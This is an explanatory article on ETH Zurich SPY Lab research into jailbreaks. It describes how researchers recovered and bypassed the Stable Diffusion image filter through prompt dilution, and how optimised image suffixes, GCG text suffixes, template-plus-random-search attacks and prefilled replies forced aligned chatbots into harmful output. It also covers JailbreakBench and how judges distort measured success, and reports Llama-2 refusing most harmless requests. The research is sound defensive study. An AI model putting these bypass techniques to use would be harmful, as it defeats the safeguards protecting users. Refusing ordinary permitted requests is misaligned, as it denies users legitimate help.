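# ETH Zurich's SPY Lab on jailbreaks and the adversarial robustness of aligned models

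## What is the SPY Lab asking, and what did its test of an image safety filter find?

The Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab) is a research group at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university of technology. It is led by Florian Tramèr, an assistant professor of computer science. The group studies the security and privacy of machine learning systems, often by attacking them. The lab says it does this to find out how badly a system can perform, so that people can make it safer. In *Florian Tramer*, a Foresight Institute profile, Tramèr says the current focus is large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

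Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the chatbots usually do refuse when people ask plainly. The lab wants to know whether they still refuse when someone searches for wording, an image or a string of nonsense characters that will make them comply.

### Typical inputs and worst inputs

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the model is still a poor assistant at that point. It follows instructions badly, because web text contains few instructions paired with good answers, and it reproduces the bias and abuse in its training text. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, those examples are tasks written as instructions.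 In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that produces refusals. This research uses "aligned" narrowly, to describe a model trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model produce content it learned to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, usually by giving the chatbot a pretext or a role to play. Jailbreaks are newer than adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a neural network behave wrongly. By 2023 researchers had studied adversarial examples for about ten years, mainly in image classifiers, where a very small change to a picture can switch its label to any other the attacker picks. Attackers usually find these inputs by running an optimisation procedure, so the inputs need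 not mean anything to a human reader. Carlini and colleagues joined the two lines of research by asking whether aligned models are also adversarially aligned, meaning still aligned when a user supplies the worst inputs anyone can find.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 9,990 out of 10,000 harmful requests gathered from ordinary users. Let f(x) be 1 if input x gets a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The typical failure rate is the average of f over the inputs people ordinarily send, which here is 0.001. The worst-case failure is the maximum of f over every input an attacker may send, which is 1 if even one input gets a harmful answer. An attacker who finds one of the ten requests that got through can reuse it and share it with others.

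A model has worst-case robustness if it behaves well on every allowed input. This is a far harder standard than good behaviour on average, and it is difficult to test. One successful attack shows that a model doesn't meet it, but a hundred failed attacks may only mean that the attacks were weak. Unless a mathematical proof covers every input, testing gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail.

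The threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, determines which inputs are allowed. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish the malicious user, who attacks the chatbot directly, from the malicious third party, who plants text that somebody else's AI assistant will process, for example in an email. The attacker can also be hypothetical. Engineers may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible conditions without believing that anyone is trying to crash it.

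ETH's share of the research varies from paper to paper. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) has four ETH authors: Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner and Tramèr. The fifth, Lennart Heim, is from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Google DeepMind led the 2023 paper on adversarial alignment, which tests aligned models with optimised inputs. Other authors are at Stanford and the University of Washington, and Tramèr is the only one from ETH. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a shared benchmark for comparing jailbreaks and defences. Its twelve authors come from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH, EPFL in Lausanne and Sony AI, with Edoardo Debenedetti and Tramèr from ETH.

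The 2022 study is the earliest of these, and it tested a different kind of target. Rando and colleagues examined the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The filter was a separate component that checked each image after the model generated it and blocked some from reaching the user. The study did not test safety training, so its results give no direct evidence on whether trained refusals withstand attacks.

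### How the Stable Diffusion filter worked

Stability AI, the company behind the release, announced Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened it to the public 12 days later. The filter entered the code only three days before the public release, and it had no documentation. Rando and colleagues worked out its operation from the source code:

1. The user types a prompt and Stable Diffusion generates an image.
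2. CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers, converts the image into a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding. CLIP's training puts a picture and a fitting caption close together.
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each of 17 stored vectors, one for each unwanted concept. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.
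4. Each concept has its own threshold, somewhere between 0.18 and 0.22. If the image exceeds any one of them, the user gets a black square.

The 17 stored vectors were CLIP embeddings of short phrases. The developers published the vectors but not the phrases, so outsiders could run the filter but could not read what it was meant to block.

Three more vectors stood for "special care" concepts. When an image matched one of these, the filter added 0.01 to the image's score on each of the 17 other concepts. An image that scored 0.185 against a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass, but after a special-care match its score rose to 0.195 and the user got the black square. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reprints code that works this way, and the main text of the lab's 2022 paper agrees. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses the two cases.

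Rando and colleagues used a technique from password cracking to recover the phrases. Websites commonly store a password as a hash, a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who suspects that the password is an ordinary word can hash a dictionary and look for a match. The team did the same with CLIP, using common English words, published lists of obscenities and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. A similarity of 1 meant an exact match. CLIP is much weaker than a real hash because it gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings, so near misses helped the team guess two-word phrases. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent.

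They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. All 17 referred to nudity or sex. The three special-care concepts referred to children. Nothing on the list covered violence or gore.

After the paper came out, the team learned of a plain-text list in a repository belonging to LAION, the nonprofit that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed the exact matches. It also showed that in one of the two near matches, the guess referred to a person where the real phrase referred to a child.

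### What got through, and what the filter blocked by mistake

The filter had no concept for violence, so it let violent images through. These included violence against children, because a special-care match only made the filter stricter about the 17 sexual concepts. The filter mainly targeted sexual content, and many direct requests for it returned only a black square. Requests that surrounded the same content with unrelated detail often succeeded, and about half the images from one such request got past the filter. Rando and colleagues call this technique prompt dilution, and it requires no knowledge of the hidden concepts.

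A toy filter for pictures of dogs shows why. Suppose each image is represented by three numbers, for how much dog, street and crowd it contains, and the concept "dog" is the vector (1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A close-up of a dog might be (3, 1, 1). Its dot product with "dog" is 3 and its length is √11, about 3.32, so the similarity is about 0.90. The same dog in a busy market might be (3, 4, 5). The dot product is still 3, but the length is √50, about 7.07, so the similarity drops to 0.42. A filter that blocks images with a similarity above 0.6 would block the first picture and pass the second, although both contain the same amount of dog.

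Real CLIP vectors have 768 numbers, none of them labelled "dog", and the real thresholds are near 0.2, but the geometry is the same. The score reflects how much of the whole picture a concept accounts for, which is the wrong measure for a safety filter because one explicit part makes an image explicit no matter how much harmless scenery surrounds it. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the image into parts and checking each one, which in the toy case would raise the dog's score back to 0.90. They also suggest retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or screening the text prompt as well, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E. They did not build or test any of these fixes. They suspected that dilution would also defeat the special-care check, but left this as a hypothesis.

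The filter also blocked harmless images. When the team asked for a harmless swimming-pool scene with Donald Trump, it blocked 8 of 15 images. It blocked none when the same scene featured Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. With only 15 images, a standard 95% confidence interval for the blocking rate in this one scene runs from roughly 30% to 75%. The contrast between names is more telling than the rate. The filter had no rule about politicians, but CLIP's embedding space happened to place pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work).

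Other users got similar errors. Boykis got a black square while trying to make a picture of dolphins. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) chose other classifiers over the built-in one because of its high false positive rate. The 2022 study did not measure how often the filter fails across a representative set of prompts, so the examples can't establish an overall error rate. They do show that failures exist and are easy to produce, which is enough to answer a worst-case question.

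How much the failures matter depends on the threat model. People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers could run it without the filter, so the filter did little to stop a determined user. The filter mattered most to developers who built applications on the model and relied on it to protect their users. Rando and colleagues concluded that it was probably unsuitable for applications that needed high safety standards.

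### The case against secrecy

Rando and colleagues also argue that secrecy about the filter hurts those developers. A company building an app for children could not learn from any document that the filter ignored gore, so it had no reason to add a second filter that caught it. The researchers appeal to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. A developer could also use the same unreadable vectors for censorship, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The researchers make a similar criticism of OpenAI, which had described DALL·E's filter in general terms without listing the concepts it blocked.

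When the team shared its findings, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the list to spare users exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid concern but judge that the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, natolambert gave a different reason, writing that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The secrecy did little to achieve this, because an attacker could uncover the list with about a minute of computing, and an attacker using dilution did not need it.

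The paper's proposals come mostly from ordinary software security. Developers should document their safety measures openly and publish a regularly updated record of known failures, as the security industry does for software flaws. They should have a security policy and a named contact for people who find problems, and they should release new models in stages, with safety measures in place from the first stage. They should also address safety at the design stage, above all by removing unwanted material from the training data, which the authors thought likely to prevent far more misuse than any output filter.

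The comparison with software is weak in one respect. A company can patch software it still controls, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so a public record of failures stays useful to attackers for longer. But these particular failures took very little skill to find, and the lack of disclosure mainly kept them from people who were trying to build something safe.

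### What later releases changed

Stability AI moved towards the last of those proposals within months, though its announcements don't credit the paper. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it filtered adult content out of the training images for version 2.0, in November 2022. Explicit pictures became harder to make, which Fortune (2022) attributed to this filtering. A copy of the version 2 documentation on Hugging Face gives the cut-off as a score of 0.1 on LAION's detector and labels it conservative.

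Some users protested. According to The Decoder, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that they could train explicit content back in themselves, and that no critic had explained why one model should contain both explicit images and images of children. Version 2.1 followed in December with a looser filter on the training data. Like the output filter, the strict training-data filter had produced false positives, removing many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledges in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that users had to work harder to generate such pictures.

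The older models stayed in circulation much longer. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway ML withdrew an early, lightly filtered version only in August 2024, after Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for explicit imagery. By then Stability AI was using several layers of protection. Its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 lists training-data filters, safety fine-tuning, tests by outside experts before release, and filters on both prompts and images in its online service. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) sets rules for people who run the weights on their own machines, but it cannot block the images they generate.

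In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether cleaning the training data works as well as Rando and colleagues expected. They trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then tested each version with 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. On adversarial prompts, 28.2% of the images were unsafe when the training set was 5% unsafe, and 18.3% were unsafe when every flagged image had been removed. On safe prompts the rate was about 1% whatever the training data, so an evaluation that used only ordinary requests would have missed the benefit.

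Friedrich and colleagues tried a stricter cleaning of the training data, keeping an image only if four separate classifiers all passed it, one of them the old Stable Diffusion safety checker. The resulting model still produced unsafe images on 13.6% of the full set of prompts, compared with 16.6% after ordinary cleaning. They suspect that the model can assemble unsafe scenes from parts that are individually harmless. Further training the ordinarily cleaned model on a small, entirely safe set of attractive pictures raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. They did not compare data cleaning with an output filter, so the 2022 claim that cleaning works much better is still untested. They do note that cleaning has a lasting advantage for models with public weights, because users can remove a filter that runs alongside the model but would have to train the model further to undo the effects of cleaning.

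## Does safety training hold up when inputs are optimised against it?

Safety training, unlike the Stable Diffusion filter, changes the model's own weights. Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety-trained models still refuse when inputs are optimised against them. Their text attacks mostly failed on a safety-trained chatbot, but their image attacks worked every time. They argued that the text attacks were too weak for their failure to be good evidence of safety.

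### The attacker's goal

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find a prompt that makes a model generate toxic text. They chose toxic language over other harms, such as dangerous instructions, because software can check for it fairly easily. Their test is a crude word search. The attacker picks a target, such as a swear word, and succeeds if it appears anywhere in the output. In one case the chatbot swore as intended, then added that it was joking and that its programming required politeness. The test counted this as a success. Such errors make attacks look stronger than they are, so they can't explain the low success rates below.

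Chat software limits what the attacker can change. It puts markers around each message to show who is speaking. The attacker can write anything in their own message, but cannot alter the earlier conversation or the marker after the message that tells the model to start its reply. Earlier work let the attacker choose the words immediately before the output, which makes an attack much easier.

The attacker also needs a quantity to optimise. Optimising isToxic directly would mean generating a whole reply for every candidate prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and tracing gradients back through all those steps. Carlini and colleagues instead maximised the probability that the reply would open with a chosen harmful phrase, which takes a single pass through the model. They found that once a reply starts harmfully, the model continues that way without further intervention. This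 makes sense because each new token depends on the text so far, including the model's own opening. If a reply begins "Sure, here is a soup recipe", the most likely continuation is a recipe.

### Text attacks on three models

Carlini and colleagues tried two existing attacks. ARCA swaps one token at a time, while GBDA searches over blends of tokens and then converts the result into real text. Each attack could add 30 tokens to an otherwise harmless conversation and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attack tokens came before the user's question in the "distant" setting and after it in the "nearby" setting.

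| Model | Safety training | ARCA, distant | GBDA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | None | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned version of LLaMA | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

Vicuna produced the target in at most 8% of cases. ARCA's results in the nearby setting suggest that fine-tuning helped, since its success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna. But in the distant setting ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training, so a low success rate can mean that the attack is bad at steering a model from a distance.

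### Robust model or weak attack?

To distinguish between the two explanations, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They first used brute-force search, trying a huge number of inputs until one made the model produce a rare output. The attack then had to find any input that produced the same output. At least one was known to exist, so any failure was due to the attack.

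Their example uses the word "Barack". A language model will almost always continue with "Obama", whatever came earlier. But if the text before the name is "The first name [", the model will probably continue with a closing bracket. A test case might make the bracket the target, so that the attack has to find a context that produces it.

For the real tests, they took text from Wikipedia, tried up to a million contexts for each passage, and used the least likely output as the target. They set the difficulty so that about one context in a million would produce the target. GPT-2's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, which allows 2.5 billion two-token contexts, so a test with a two-token context would have around 2,500 solutions.

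ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the researchers let the attacks use ten times as many tokens as the original problem allowed, ARCA reached 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%, so both still missed most of the solutions.

Brute force takes a lot of computation, so these tests used only GPT-2, which has no safety training. The cases also seem to have been harder than the main task, since ARCA got toxic text out of GPT-2 in up to 84% of attempts. The tests show that these attacks can miss inputs that work, but not that such inputs exist for Vicuna. Either explanation could still account for Vicuna's 8%.

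### Why images were easier

The result was much clearer for models that accept images. The ones Carlini and colleagues tested convert an image into the same kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. The attack starts from random pixels and adjusts them for up to 500 steps, again to make the model more likely to begin its response with harmful text.

The image attack succeeded in every case on every model. The mean distortion, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter, 2.51 for the instruction-tuned version of Mini GPT-4, 2.71 for the version trained on human preferences, and 0.86 for LLaVA. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by these averages the others needed only about three to five times as much distortion. The comparison between the two Mini GPT-4 versions bears more directly on safety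 training, and the difference between them is negligible given how widely both varied between trials.

Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, explain why text is harder to optimise than images. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can change one from 0.50 to 0.51, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small step well. The attacker can also adjust thousands of pixels at once, each in the direction that helps. Changing text means swapping whole tokens, and the gradient predicts the effect of such large changes poorly. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a string of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions with the roughly 32,000 tokens that Llama models use.

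Some later models removed part of this advantage. Chameleon, a Meta model, turns each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list, which stops gradients from reaching the pixels. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024), a Meta project with Tramèr as a co-author, presents an attack that trains a smooth substitute for that step and optimises images through it. With the substitute in place, the images succeeded on 71.3% of 80 harmful requests, compared with 63.8% for optimised text, and needed a little over a third as much computation. When the researchers restored Chameleon's normal conversion step, the same images succeeded on only 47.5% of requests, which is worse than the text attack.

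### Do the images work on closed models?

The 2023 paper couldn't test its image attack on GPT-4 or Gemini because their image features were not yet public. The attack needs white-box access, so anyone targeting a closed model would have to build the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer among more than 40 open models. The images always jailbroke the model they were optimised against, and optimisation took about as long whether or not its language model had safety training. They had little or no effect on other models, even when the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once. Transfer worked only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and shared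 training data, the second model's harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model the image was optimised against. Optimising against eight near-copies together brought most targets close to 87.5%, but an attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a closed commercial model.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why optimised images failed to transfer between these models. It treats text as the models' shared input, whereas an image acts more like a disturbance to a model's internal activity, which each model organises in its own way. In its experiments, optimised text transferred between some of the models where images had failed to, most strongly between those built on the same language model family.

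A newer method has had some success on closed systems. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, built one image on a small open model and tried it on three commercial ones:

| Closed model | No attack | With the image attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
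| Average | 20% | 32% |

These were small or older models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. The attack also changed the wording of each request, so the image may account for only part of the 12-point gain. Image attacks have transferred to closed models, but they work much less reliably there than on models whose weights the attacker can see.

### The conjecture and its first test

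Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text optimisation might make an aligned model produce harmful output. They based this on the image attacks, which showed that some input vectors cause harmful replies, and the brute-force test, which showed that existing text attacks miss solutions. But an image can produce vectors that match no word, so the success of an image attack doesn't guarantee that some string of words would have the same effect.

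The evidence came in July 2023, when a team that included Carlini and Nasr published an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes how GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to a request, that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests them on the model.

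The harder of its two tasks required the model to output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety on human preferences. GBDA scored 0% on both models, much as it had on Vicuna in the earlier paper, but GCG's success shows that Vicuna had withstood GBDA because the attack was weak.

The other task counted any real attempt to comply as a success. The team optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When given the same objective, AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. So part of the gain came from optimising for agreement instead of a particular toxic phrase, and the stronger search mattered most on the model with more safety training.

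Some suffixes also transferred to closed models. The team tried several on each of 388 requests and counted a success if any one worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% without a suffix. The best single suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, so allowing several attempts raised the rates considerably.

Transferred attacks were too imprecise to force exact strings. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, two of them from ETH, instead optimised text using the token probabilities that the closed model returned. For up to 20 cents per string, they got GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce 86% of 574 harmful strings. The starting prompt produced about 28% without any search. OpenAI later restricted the information this attack relied on, which made it far more expensive.

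### Were some models robust after all?

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reported 100% success on many models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. They used 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, as judge, rated the reply 10 out of 10. Their main attack combined a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search, and they adapted it to each model.

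On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone had a 0% success rate, so an evaluator who stopped there would have called the model perfectly robust. Adding a searched suffix raised the rate to about 50%. Starting the search for each harder request from a suffix that had worked on an easier one raised it to 100%.

Anthropic's interface did not show token probabilities for Claude models, so the researchers could not use random search, but it did let users write the beginning of the model's reply. In the 2023 experiments, attackers could not change anything after their own message. Now they could write the opening words that the other attacks had to search for. The researchers reached a 100% attack success rate this way on every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that around 20% of the successes the judge counted for Claude 2.1 were false, compared with below 5% for the other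 models.

The strongest evidence that safety training holds up comes from Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran GCG on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies. Suffixes built on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, had almost no effect on the six models trained with preference optimisation, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Attacking those models directly was often difficult too. Three suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, even though each search could run for 24 hours.

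Models trained to refuse by fine-tuning on examples were much weaker. After 100 steps, the suffixes had raised the rate of harmful replies by 40 points or more on most of these models, but had not raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna belongs to the weaker group, so GCG's success against it was a poor guide to how models with more thorough safety training would hold up. Preference optimisation may not be the whole reason for the difference, though. When Meade and colleagues trained a small model, the preference-optimised version broke as quickly as the fine-tuned one. They suggest that the model may have been too small or had too little training data.

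The three results on Llama-2-Chat look contradictory until one compares what each team asked of a suffix:

| Study | Model size | What one suffix had to do | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* | 7B | Work on 100 new requests | Check for refusal or evasion | 84% success |
| Meade and colleagues | 13B | Work on 25 varied requests | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 4-point average gain |
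| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 7B, 13B and 70B | Work on one request, with a template | GPT-4 | 100% success |

A suffix that has to work on 25 requests is much harder to find than one made for a single request. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used the template and started from results on easier requests. The difference in judges can't explain most of the gap, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also got near-perfect scores in almost all cases with other judges, including a later version of Llama Guard.

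One successful attack is enough to show that a model lacks worst-case robustness, and Llama-2-Chat lacked it. Its 4-point result has the same weakness as Vicuna's 8% in 2023, since both came from attacks that missed inputs better methods later found. Meade and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable suffixes for these models don't exist. Their results are better evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Thorough safety training made a reusable suffix hard to find, which matters if most attackers copy existing jailbreaks and few have the time or skill to build their own.

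The chatbots in these text experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not measure current models. Attack methods have also improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised text attacks that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods on open models.

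## How can the success of a jailbreak be measured?

Reported success rates for attacks on Llama-2-Chat ranged from almost zero to 100%, partly because there was no agreed test and each team chose its own requests, settings and judge. Researchers also calculated costs and success rates differently. Many withheld their prompts, or relied on private code or on commercial models that could change at any time, so others couldn't repeat their work. Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench in 2024 to make results comparable.

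### What JailbreakBench standardised

The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as fraud, malware and privacy. The team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from existing collections, leaving out duplicates and requests that no text could fulfil. The benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that illegally used donations for private gain. The harmless requests help to identify models that refuse anything containing an alarming word.

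JailbreakBench runs every attack under the same conditions on up to four models: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It fixes each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. It also cuts replies off at 150 tokens and makes the model always pick its most probable next token, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. An archive stores each attack's prompts, the replies, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries, and a public leaderboard shows the results.

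Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as:

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true

Here G is the harmful goal, P is the attacker's prompt, which can be any string of tokens, and LLM(P) is the model's reply. Suppose a model is trained to refuse cooking questions, and G is a soup recipe. The attack succeeds if the judge accepts the reply as a soup recipe, even if nobody tries the recipe. The accuracy of the measurement therefore depends on the judge, since a reply that promises a recipe and then stops counts as a success if the judge accepts it.

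### Choosing a judge

The team compared six automated judges with human labels. Three experts labelled 200 attack prompts and replies. They agreed about 95% of the time, and the team treated their majority vote as the correct label. The team then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with labels | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
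| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that a judge counts as jailbreaks, and the false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks that it misses. String matching does badly because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense.

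These errors can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose 200 of an attacker's 1,000 attempts (20%) truly succeed. String matching catches 182 of the 200 but also counts 514 of the 800 failures, so it reports a success rate of about 70%. Llama-3-70B catches 189 and wrongly counts 93, so it reports about 28%. Llama Guard reports 15%, which is closer to the true rate, but only because the failures it wrongly counts partly offset the 122 real jailbreaks it misses.

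Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge. GPT-4 was about as accurate, but it cost more and OpenAI could change it. Their instructions to the judge require specific harmful content, so a reply that merely agrees to help does not count as a successful jailbreak. Chao and colleagues also bar anyone submitting an attack or defence from using this judge during development, because a method tuned to the judge could exploit its mistakes.

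### The 2024 results

The team tested four attacks. The first two were GCG and Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, which combines a template with random search. The third was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The fourth was a popular handwritten template from the website Jailbreak Chat.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
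| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

These figures, like the earlier ones, are now history. Llama-2 again looks almost perfect under three attacks and broken under the fourth.

GCG's 3% on Llama-2 is also far below the 84% that its inventors reported on the same 7B model. Chao and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Harder requests probably explain little of this gap, because GCG succeeded on only one in 18 (6%) of the requests taken from its inventors' own dataset. Technical details may have contributed. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that mishandling an invisible space token could cut GCG's success rate on this Llama-2 model by 28%.

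The effort each attack requires is easier to compare than before, but not fully. GCG used 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna, PAIR used 34, and random search used 2. The last figure leaves out the work of writing the template and finding a good starting suffix, so it covers only reusing the attack.

Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless partner requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Random search still jailbroke Llama-2 despite its high refusal rate. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so the attack success rate should be read alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests.

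JailbreakBench includes several defences, such as a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. The team tested them with transfer attacks, reusing prompts that had worked on the undefended model. The perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%, because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, but left the handwritten template's at 90%. An attacker who knew about the filter would write readable prompts. The scores in the defence table are therefore only a lower bound on vulnerability, and an adaptive attack could succeed much more often.

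The rules also exclude some real attacks. The benchmark covers only text, and attackers cannot change the system prompt or write the start of the model's reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on Claude models by writing the start of the reply.

### How reliable are the scores?

Beyer and colleagues argue that safety evaluations are too noisy to support many of the comparisons researchers make, partly because the test sets are small. With JailbreakBench's 100 requests, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%, so an attack that scores 55% may be no better than one that scores 50%.

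Another reason is that researchers can reasonably set up the same test in different ways. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several defensible combinations of chat format, numerical precision and token filtering, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it fell to 47%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a newer attempt at a common standard, also raises the concern that a difference between two systems' results may come from how they were tested.

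They also object to making the model always choose its most probable token, since real chatbots usually pick among likely tokens at random. Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 100 tries. Under the benchmark's setting, it would probably refuse, but a user who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Repeated attempts inflate an attack's measured success rate when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 11.6% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 71% of requests after ten tries at each. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the inflation should be smaller, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that Best-of-N, which may try thousands of variations of a request, benefits disproportionately from judges' false positives.

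That study tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on replies from four open models under five attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because people labelled only the replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The study also didn't test Llama-3-70B as a judge.

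The study recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real jailbreaks. In the earlier example, Llama-3-70B flagged 282 attempts, of which 189 were real jailbreaks, a precision of 67%. Multiplying 28.2% by 67% gives 18.9%, close to the true 20%. But precision varies between attacks and models, so somebody has to check a sample by hand each time. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for every new attack or defence.

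Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Small datasets require fewer queries, which matters when a single attack can take hundreds of thousands. They are also enough when the effect is large. Telling 90% from 3%, for example, doesn't take 10,000 requests. The noise matters most for rankings of attacks or defences with similar scores.

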